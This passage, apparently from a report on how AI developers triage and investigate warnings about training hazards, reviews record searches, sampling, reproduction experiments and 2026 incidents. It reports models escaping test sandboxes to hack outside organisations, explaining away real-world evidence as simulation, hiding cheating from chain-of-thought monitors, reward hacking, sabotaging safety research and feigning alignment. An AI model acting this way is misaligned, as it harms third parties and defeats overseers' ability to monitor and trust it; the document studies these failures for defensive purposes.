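The most ambitious remedy is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to all the companies and agencies it concerns. It would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw from the public while developers worked on a fix. The center is needed because some flaws transfer from one model to another. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Appel links these flaws to similar training data or architectures.

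Since then, some of the same researchers have built FLARE-AI, a website that produces a standard report and is meant to deliver it to many organisations at once. It has six required questions and accepts reports of hazards as well as incidents. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it in July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. At that point it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They estimated that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more.

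FLARE-AI also connects to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities. CERT's experts will review incoming reports and, where necessary, arrange disclosure to the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This arrangement is close to the coordination centre that the 2025 paper proposed.

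Neither service fully solves the problem of shared techniques. FLARE-AI chooses recipients partly based on the model named in the report, but an outsider rarely knows which other companies trained their models in the same way. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data.

### A triage test

Triage means quickly sorting warnings by how much attention they deserve. A developer can base this first decision on six criteria.

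| Criterion | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Were its earlier warnings right, and what does it gain if people believe this one? | A good record makes a claim more credible, while a strong interest makes exaggeration more likely |
| Mechanism | Does the source explain how the technique causes the harm? | The explanation gives the developer something to test and shows which conditions matter |
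| Replication | Has anyone else found the same thing independently? | One result may come from chance or a mistake |
| Closeness | How similar are the tested model and its training to the developer's own? | A true finding may not apply |
| Severity | How bad would the harm be, and could anyone reverse it? | Severe harm justifies work on an unlikely hazard |
| Cost of a quick check | What could one or two people find out in a few days? | If checking is cheap, there is little point in debating credibility first |

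A source's record matters most when the new claim resembles the old ones. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. These results lend some credibility to Anthropic's later claims about cryptography, but they are little evidence of how well it judges training methods. A researcher with no record may still have excellent evidence.

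A plausible mechanism can mislead. When patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, the difference was attributed to naproxen's supposed protection of the heart. Apparent replication can mislead too, because ten news articles about the same experiment report only one finding. To judge how closely a warning matches its own use of the technique, the developer should compare the warning with its training code rather than its policy.

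Some claims are easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify because it only makes an attack faster. A computer-checked proof would help, but experts might still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

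A warning about training often raises some questions that are easy to answer and others that are hard. For example, a developer can find out from its code and logs, perhaps within hours, whether a grader could read the chain of thought, but it needs experiments to find out whether that access made the model less honest. The developer should answer the easy questions first, because the answers may make the experiments unnecessary.

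Even a small chance of finding a fault can justify a quick check. Suppose the check takes ten hours, and finding the fault now would save 2,000 hours of repairs later. The check is worth doing if the chance of finding the fault is more than 0.5%, even without counting any harm to users.

A developer can close a warning at this stage if it has confirmed that it doesn't use the technique, or if the claim comes with neither evidence nor a plausible mechanism. It should record the reason in case new evidence appears, as with a drug safety signal that isn't validated. It should give all other warnings at least the quick check. If the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, the developer should begin a full investigation immediately and consider an interim restriction, even if nobody has replicated the finding.

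### A warning from a competitor

A competitor may benefit if its warning persuades others to delay a product or give up a useful technique. The largest companies have a lot at stake. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and were trying to impress investors while assuring governments that their models were safe.

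A competitor's stake in the outcome weakens its warning, but the warning is still evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real. If a neutral expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it weren't, the expert's warning should raise the developer's estimate from 20% to about 82%. A competitor might also warn 90% of the time if the hazard were real, but 30% of the time if it weren't. Its warning alone should raise the estimate from 20% to about 43%.

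The developer can ask the competitor for the training settings, test prompts and results behind the claim. If the competitor doesn't want to give these to a rival, an independent laboratory could examine them. The developer can also find out whether the competitor has stopped using the technique. If it has, its warning is more believable, because it has given up the technique's benefits and isn't only recommending caution to others.

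Past findings that went against a company's interests are also good evidence of honesty. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. The favourable result for o3 makes the criticism of the other two OpenAI models easier to believe.

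The developer receiving the warning also has an interest in finding it false, because it could then carry on as planned. So the people responsible for launching a product are badly placed to judge a rival's motives. The developer should also decide independently whether to delay, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could violate competition law.

### A warning without the details

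On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and two other US government offices issued a joint warning about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. They announced on the NSA's website that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that should withstand quantum computers.

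Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but refused to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and were keeping their methods secret. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both now planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

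The warning concerned everyone who uses the affected cryptography, not only AI developers. Nobody outside a small group could examine the mechanism or tell which systems it threatened, but there were still good reasons to believe the warning. Two competitors had separately found weaknesses, a government agency had called the discovery valid, and both companies were doing expensive work on their own systems. Anthropic had also published sound cryptographic results before.

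Some of the apparent support added less evidence. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner, so its confirmation was not another independent finding. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a faster move to the new standards, but a company can support that policy without having checked the mathematics.

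Secrecy also caused problems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how security experts tried to work out the missing details. Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to break a widely used type of encryption without a quantum computer. Others confused the secret findings with research that Anthropic had published two days before the NSA's warning. Outside cryptographers judged that research harmless to systems in use. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades, which could disable important systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

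Organisations could still respond sensibly, because the recommended measure did not depend on the secret details. Post-quantum standards already existed, and many organisations had planned to adopt them. They could speed up that work without switching everything at once. Britain, for example, kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

A warning about AI training that kept the details secret would be harder to use, because developers have no agreed replacement for most training methods. If a government announced only that "a common training method" was dangerous, a developer would not know what to stop or where to look. The sender should at least name the technique, the conditions under which the hazard appears and a sign the developer can look for.

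If the sender won't publish the details behind its warning, the developer should ask for one or two of its own employees to see them in confidence. Failing that, the sender could answer specific questions, such as whether the hazard arises when the grader sees only the final answer. The developer should also ask when the sender expects to release more, so that a temporary precaution doesn't continue indefinitely by default.

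The case for secrecy is also weaker for most training hazards. Criminals or foreign governments could use a new attack on encryption as soon as they learned how it worked. Knowing that a grader can accidentally teach a model to hide its plans is much less useful to an attacker, and other developers need that knowledge to protect their own models. Poisoned training data is an exception, because describing how to make it could help someone repeat the attack. A company may also want to protect trade secrets, but it can usually describe a hazard without publishing its whole training process.

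### Too many warnings, and who should decide

Developers could object that taking every warning seriously would overwhelm them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cautions that badly designed sharing can burden companies with "low-value noise".

Triaging every warning takes much less work than fully investigating each one. Suppose a company receives 500 warnings a year and spends half an hour on each, or 250 hours in all. If it then gives one in ten a quick check lasting eight hours, that adds 400 hours. The total of 650 hours is about a third of one employee's working year. Full investigations take far more time, but only a few warnings should get that far.

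The number of warnings could rise if people used AI to produce many plausible reports. A developer can limit the work of reviewing them by asking for a standard form, combining duplicates and prioritizing reports whose evidence it can reproduce. It should not require proof of harm, because a hazard warning is most useful before the harm happens.

The company also needs one named person responsible for the decision. The Forum notes that information can fail to reach those who need it when nobody has the job of receiving or acting on it. A warning about training could easily end up in a security inbox, where the staff know about software attacks but have no access to training records.

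The person who handles warnings should be a senior employee outside the teams that use the technique, with authority to see training logs, order a check and impose an interim restriction. The research team will understand the method best and should supply the facts, and lawyers should advise on confidentiality and reporting. Neither should be able to close a warning alone, because the research team may be reluctant to give up a method that works well and lawyers may worry about what a search would reveal.

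A deadline of two working days for the first triage decision, and a deputy to cover absences, would keep warnings from sitting unread. If the chief executive overrules a restriction because it would delay a release, the person responsible for handling warnings should be able to appeal to the board. That person also needs permission to see confidential details from other companies and to order a check without telling everyone involved why.

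## Searching one's own records for the same fault

Once a developer decides that a warning deserves a check, it has to find out whether it uses the technique and whether the hazard has already appeared in its own work. To do this, it conducts a look-back review, a search of past training runs, tests and logs. It can search only the records it kept, so it has to start keeping them before any warning arrives.

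### What a developer needs on file

Suppose someone warns that graders should not read a model's chain of thought, because the model may learn to hide its plans. The developer then needs to know what text each grader received in every training run for every model it still uses. Engineers may have changed the code since they trained the older models, so the developer needs the version that ran at the time, and ideally some of the exact inputs to the graders.

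For other warnings, the developer needs to search different records. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training, and an environment is a training task together with the software in which the model works on it.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The parent model, and the checkpoint from which training started | Could this model have inherited the fault? |
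| The source of each data set, including any model that wrote part of it | Did a faulty model help to train this one? |
| Each environment and reward function, in the version used, with samples of what the grader received | Did we reward something we meant to leave alone? |
| The code and settings of each run, with dates | When did the fault begin, and which models came after it? |
| Full transcripts of tests, with the prompt, the network settings and the name of the firm that ran them | Has the hazard already caused harm? |
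| A list of the products that use each model | Whom do we have to tell? |

Saved checkpoints also let a developer test an explanation long after training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first version's training included a few environments designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The second version's training left them out. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable.

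After Mythos 5 behaved recklessly in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic compared it with a model that started from the same mid-training checkpoint but trained on more of these environments. The median score was 2 for the comparison model and 4 for Mythos 5 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how readily a model argued its way past evidence or rules, where 10 is worst. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the environments out. It could make the comparison because it still had the checkpoint and knew which environments each version had used.

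Some of the records may belong to someone else. If an outside firm runs a developer's tests, the contract should require the firm to keep transcripts and network logs and to hand them over quickly.

### Why a model's ancestry matters

Because developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, a fault can outlast the practice that caused it. Redwood Research worries that this will make faults in OpenAI's models hard to fix.

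Reading the training data may not reveal the problem. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

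They repeated the experiment with a teacher they had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of their open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

The effect depended on a shared base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Traits also passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to the paper, began training from the same initial weights despite their different names.

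Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this in a simplified case. Suppose the teacher and student start from identical weights, and a small change *t* in the teacher's weights gives it its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs, so the teacher's outputs change by *Jt*. One small training step to imitate those outputs changes the student's weights by *s* = *c*·*J*ᵀ(*Jt*), where the positive number *c* sets the step size. The overlap between the two weight changes is *t*·*s* = *c*|*Jt*|², which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at worst neither towards nor away from them, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own *J*, and the argument fails.

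A developer that finds a fault in one model should trace every model that descends from it and every data set the faulty model helped generate. It should first check models that share the faulty model's starting weights and were trained on its outputs, even if those outputs were filtered. Using a different base model only partly reduces the risk, because any student model can learn by ordinary imitation to leave out certain kinds of reasoning if the old model's transcripts visibly omit them.

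### The reviews of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies discovered the same problem in how they tested unreleased models' hacking skills. They ran these tests with the usual safeguards reduced, often in environments that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. The companies believed that the test environments had no internet connection.

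OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that models under test had reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on July 23. That day it found signs that Claude may have reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It had searched 141,006 runs, and the incidents came from six of them, four of which involved the same outside organisation.

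On Monday, July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, a week after the review began, and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

Irregular was meanwhile notifying its other customers. OpenAI (2026) says that the firm told it on July 29 that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website. Irregular also mentioned related incidents at other companies. OpenAI disclosed the incident involving its model on August 4 and stressed that it was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

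The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a different fault on the same day. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had given models internet access on purpose, to learn what they could do under permissive conditions. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving an OpenAI model. AISI hadn't told the models how they were allowed to use the internet. A developer that searched only for accidental connections would not have found this problem.

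Meta was the next developer to disclose an incident. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates the disclosure to August 5 and says the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had gained access to an outside organisation's systems during a test by Irregular. A Meta spokesperson said the company was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

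On August 31 two organisations reported on wider searches. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of models hacking third parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a search of recent internal evaluations, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The search found several faulty settings that models had used, but no case in which this had compromised an outside system.

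Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem had begun about three months earlier than the July report suggested.

On September 18, Google confirmed three incidents that *The Wall Street Journal* had reported. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that they took place in May, again in tests that Irregular ran. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant companies in late July, which suggests that Google knew of the incidents about seven weeks before the public did.

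Anthropic found its incidents by searching, while OpenAI learned of the fault from its supplier. Only Irregular could see all its customers' tests, so a single review of its systems could have alerted every one of them. A developer that finds a fault in a supplier's environment should ask which other customers used that environment and whether the supplier has told them.

The incidents also show that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, and the organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't detected anything. A developer that waits for a complaint before searching its records may never search them.

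### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July review covered runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a group of runs in which Claude could also reach the internet. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine independently.

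The quick search was still the right choice because it let Anthropic warn the affected organisations within days. But a fast first search needs a second one that doesn't depend on the same assumptions. Here the fault was a mistaken belief about which environments had internet access, so the company's beliefs about access were a poor way to choose which runs to examine.

Anthropic's second search was much wider, covering about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

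Finding the known cases is a useful check on the scan's sensitivity, the probability that it detects an incident if there is one. But with only four known cases, a scan that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like. A developer can test a scan more thoroughly by planting a few dozen artificial cases in the logs, including some unlike any the developer has seen, and counting how many the scan finds.

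Reviewers also have to decide how much of a transcript to trust. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A review of past records should therefore examine actions both with and without the model's explanation of them.

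Anthropic's own staff had made a similar mistake. The July report said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. An early report can safely give dates, systems and the people affected, but explanations of a model's behaviour need more time.

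Anthropic then searched its training logs for the origin of this habit. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of design errors. The rate fell as training went on, which is evidence that training wasn't steadily rewarding the habit. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and a log search often can't identify what caused a behaviour even when it shows where the behaviour occurred.

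### Anthropic's repeated chain-of-thought errors

The summer's reviews concerned tests. The accidental grading of chains of thought that Anthropic had disclosed in April was a fault in training, and it had happened more than once.

Redwood Research counts three cases. In the first, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. In the second, a technical error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the third, a separate error affected about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Redwood's post, this third error was confined to office tasks, tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

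Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic for not reworking its process after noticing the small error in Opus 4.6. Redwood suggests that many groups were building environments separately, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It acknowledges that this is speculation, but the explanation fits Anthropic's later account.

Anthropic's August 31 post covers much of the same ground as Redwood did, though Anthropic did not present it as a reply. The company traced the exposure to several faulty settings in the software that runs its training environments, and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up. By the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and added technical safeguards against exposing the chain of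 thought. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

This provides much of the reworked process that Redwood wanted, though it came too late for Mythos Preview. According to the post, human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct flags from automated monitors as false alarms, a weakness that better software alone won't fix. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. As a further safeguard, a second person could recheck a random sample of dismissed flags.

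OpenAI's experience shows why a developer shouldn't rely on its reputation. In the same post that criticised Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping chains of thought out of its grading. Outsiders had reasonably inferred that the training was clean because the models wrote openly about misbehaving, but only a search of the records could show whether it was. OpenAI later built a system to detect automatically when graders had seen the reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found that some had. Redwood Research reports that the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

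### How many samples are enough

Redwood Research argues that someone who read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would probably have caught the 8% error. If a share *p* of episodes has a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* episodes includes no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an 8% fault and 100 samples, that is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002.

The same sample would almost certainly miss a much rarer fault:

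| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 1% | About 30,000 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a rare fault, a developer needs to check about 3/*p* randomly chosen episodes, where *p* is the fraction of episodes affected. A fault in 0.01% of episodes may still be harmful, because a large training run has many episodes and the affected ones may come at an influential moment. Redwood suggests focusing some audits on such moments, including the end of training.

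The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. Redwood's estimate assumes that someone has told the reviewer that graders must not see the chain of thought. Reading more samples won't help a reviewer who doesn't know this. If a reviewer notices only half of the faulty samples, the chance of missing a fault in 8% of samples after reading 100 rises from about 0.02% to 1.7%, and a 95% chance of catching a fault in 0.01% of samples requires reading about 60,000.

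Random sampling would have been a poor way to find the cybersecurity incidents. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review contained one, so a sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000. When a single event can do serious harm, a developer needs to search every transcript automatically and have people read only those the search flags.

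A developer searching for a fault in training is often more likely to find it by sampling from every environment than by sampling episodes at random. Suppose it has 2,000 environments, one of which always shows the chain of thought to the grader and produces 0.01% of all episodes. A random sample of 2,000 episodes has only an 18% chance of including one from the faulty environment. Taking one episode from each environment also means reading 2,000 episodes, but is certain to include one from the faulty environment.

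Redwood also proposes a test that a computer can run on tens of thousands of episodes without a human reader. The developer takes a past episode, changes only the chain of thought and has the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader rescores an unchanged episode, the grader is probably reading the reasoning. The test may miss a grader that sees the reasoning but whose scores it seldom affects, so the developer should also have its software check directly which text each grader receives.

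A developer should keep a precise record of its search even if it finds nothing. "We checked 300 random episodes from this model's training and found no exposure" is much more useful than "we found no problem", because a reader can infer that a fault affecting more than about 1% of episodes would probably have turned up, while a rarer one could easily have been missed. The record should also list the runs the developer didn't search, because a later warning may concern them.

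## Reproducing the hazard

Old records can show that a developer used a suspect technique, but often not whether the technique changed its models. To find out, the developer can try to reproduce the hazard by training a model with the technique and checking for the harm.

The right experiment depends on what the developer wants to know. To check whether the finding is true, the developer should copy the original experiment as closely as it can, with the same model, data and tests. If the effect fails to appear, the first result may have been a fluke, or the published description may be missing an important detail.

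The developer should test whether the hazard arises in its own models, using its own training code and graders and changing only the suspect ingredient. A clear positive result justifies action even if nobody has repeated the original experiment. A negative result is only weak evidence against the original finding, because the two companies' models may differ in some way that matters.

To find the conditions under which the hazard appears, the developer needs many training runs that vary the amount of the ingredient, the size of the model and the type of task. This is the most expensive part of reproducing the hazard, but the results determine how much to restrict. For example, the developer might learn that it can keep a data source if it filters the data.

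Most developers should first try to reproduce the hazard in their own models, since their decision depends on whether it occurs there. If they find nothing, they should repeat the original experiment to check that their tests can detect the effect.

### How to run the experiment

Before training anything, the developer should write down which behaviour it expects to see if the warning is true, which test should show it, and how large an increase will count. Otherwise its staff can look through dozens of results and pick the ones that suit them. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a sensible rule for deciding whether fine-tuning has made a model worse. The increase in bad answers must be both statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Without the second condition, a tester who collects enough answers can make a trivial change look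 important.

The developer also needs a control, a second model that starts from the same checkpoint and trains for as long on the same tasks, but without the suspected cause. If the warning concerns tasks with loopholes, the control trains on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. Runs with identical settings can turn out differently, so each version needs several runs.

Next, the developer should vary the share of harmful examples in the training data. It should test small shares because harmful examples usually enter training by accident and in small numbers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned reward hacking when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed it, and that the behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. A developer should therefore test its models again after the later stages of training. It should also try at least two sizes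 of model. If the effect is stronger in the larger one, it may be stronger still in the product, which is probably larger than both.

If the warning is right, the test model may be dangerous. It should have no access to the company's code, real accounts or the internet. Someone should check that the model can't reach the internet, because in 2026 several developers wrongly believed that theirs couldn't. The company should also keep the model's outputs out of all other training data, since traits can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

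Someone who gains nothing from a negative result should read the plan before the experiment starts and see all the results afterwards, including those from abandoned runs.

### Penalising a model for bad reasoning

OpenAI's warning of March 2025 included a design that other developers can copy. Baker and colleagues gave a model small collections of code with failing unit tests, short programs that check whether code works. They rewarded the model when all the tests passed. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They could then detect cheating automatically by restoring the original tests and checking whether the model's code still passed.

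The experiment compared two versions of the model. The control only had to pass the tests. The other version was also penalised for alerting a monitor, a GPT-4o model that read only the chain of thought. The control learned to cheat and wrote openly about it, so by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. The penalised model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share the monitor caught fell almost to zero.

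Early in training, the model with the penalty produced more honest solutions than the control and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, the rate of cheating solutions that got past the monitor began to rise quickly. A developer that stopped its reproduction before then would have concluded that the penalty was safe and even useful.

The design needs the mechanical check because a monitor stops flagging cheating both when a model stops cheating and when it keeps cheating but no longer mentions it. A developer that relied on the monitor alone would see an apparent improvement in either case. Even the mechanical check missed some cheating, such as code that contained the expected answers.

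The experiment is limited evidence about leading models because Baker and colleagues did not use one of OpenAI's most advanced models and the cheating was crude. They acknowledge that such simple hacks worked only because the monitor couldn't see what the model did. More complicated cheating may be harder to carry out without writing down a plan, though they expect models to get better at cheating this way.

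A later paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, tested the obvious remedy of showing graders only the model's final output. It found that the reasoning can still become misleading. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. If the developer's control model is still penalized for suspicious outputs, it may therefore develop a milder form of the same problem, and the comparison will understate the harm. The developer should add another control with no such penalty.

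### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The next case began outside the large AI companies. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

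Betley's group used two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it openly, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour, which suggests that the harm came from what the insecure answers implied about the assistant's intentions. The effect also varied by model and, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

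OpenAI was a receiving developer because GPT-4o was its model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) confirmed the result in GPT-4o and tested how far it extended. They wrote training sets of wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct advice as the control. They tested each model on 44 questions, used a stricter grader than Betley's group had, and read a sample of the worst answers. Training on wrong advice in any of the eight areas led to broad misbehaviour, while training on correct advice did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when skimming the data, led to slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice.

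Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Without that experiment, a developer that relied mainly on reinforcement learning might have dismissed a warning about fine-tuning.

They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the damaged models reduced the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open-weight models, where strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Since models from different developers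 seem to share the mechanism, a developer needs a good reason to assume that its own models are immune.

It is harder to say how much bad data is needed, because the answer depends on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the same questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as Python code, as in the harmful training data.

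| Bad material in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data | Share of the data | How the testers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | Plain questions | Some misalignment |
| Insecure code mixed with secure code (Wang and colleagues) | 75% | Plain questions | Mild misalignment |
| Insecure code mixed with conversations (Dubiński and colleagues) | Up to 90% | Plain questions | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned |
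| The same | 20% | Answer as Python code | 22.3% of answers misaligned |

A developer that asked only plain questions would have passed a model that gave bad answers more than a fifth of the time in another format. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem when they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, were poisonous. The model behaved normally when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

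They also found a problem with one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on openly requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, as Betley's group had reported, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the training data. The rate for GPT-4o on such questions was only 0.3%, so a control that produces almost no misalignment in one model may produce more in another.

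Given these results, the developer should add test questions in the style of the suspect training data to its protocol. It should also try intermediate doses of that data, because on certain questions the misbehaviour peaked at a moderate share of insecure code and then declined.

### Reward hacking in production training

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a hazard that could arise from ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research and pretending to share its developer's goals.

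Outsiders couldn't repeat this exactly because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment with public models and tools. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), covers four models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some models learned about the cheats from instructions that also prohibited using them. Others learned about them from made-up documents, such as news articles and blog posts. The control models had the same training with the cheats disabled.

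Most of the models learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. One version of the smallest model did so 65% of the time, while a second run with the same settings did so 39% of the time. Both runs misbehaved much less on the other tests. The control for these runs had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the cheating may not explain the whole increase. The largest model showed almost no increase in misbehaviour after it learned about the cheats from its instructions, and in one variation it behaved better than its control.

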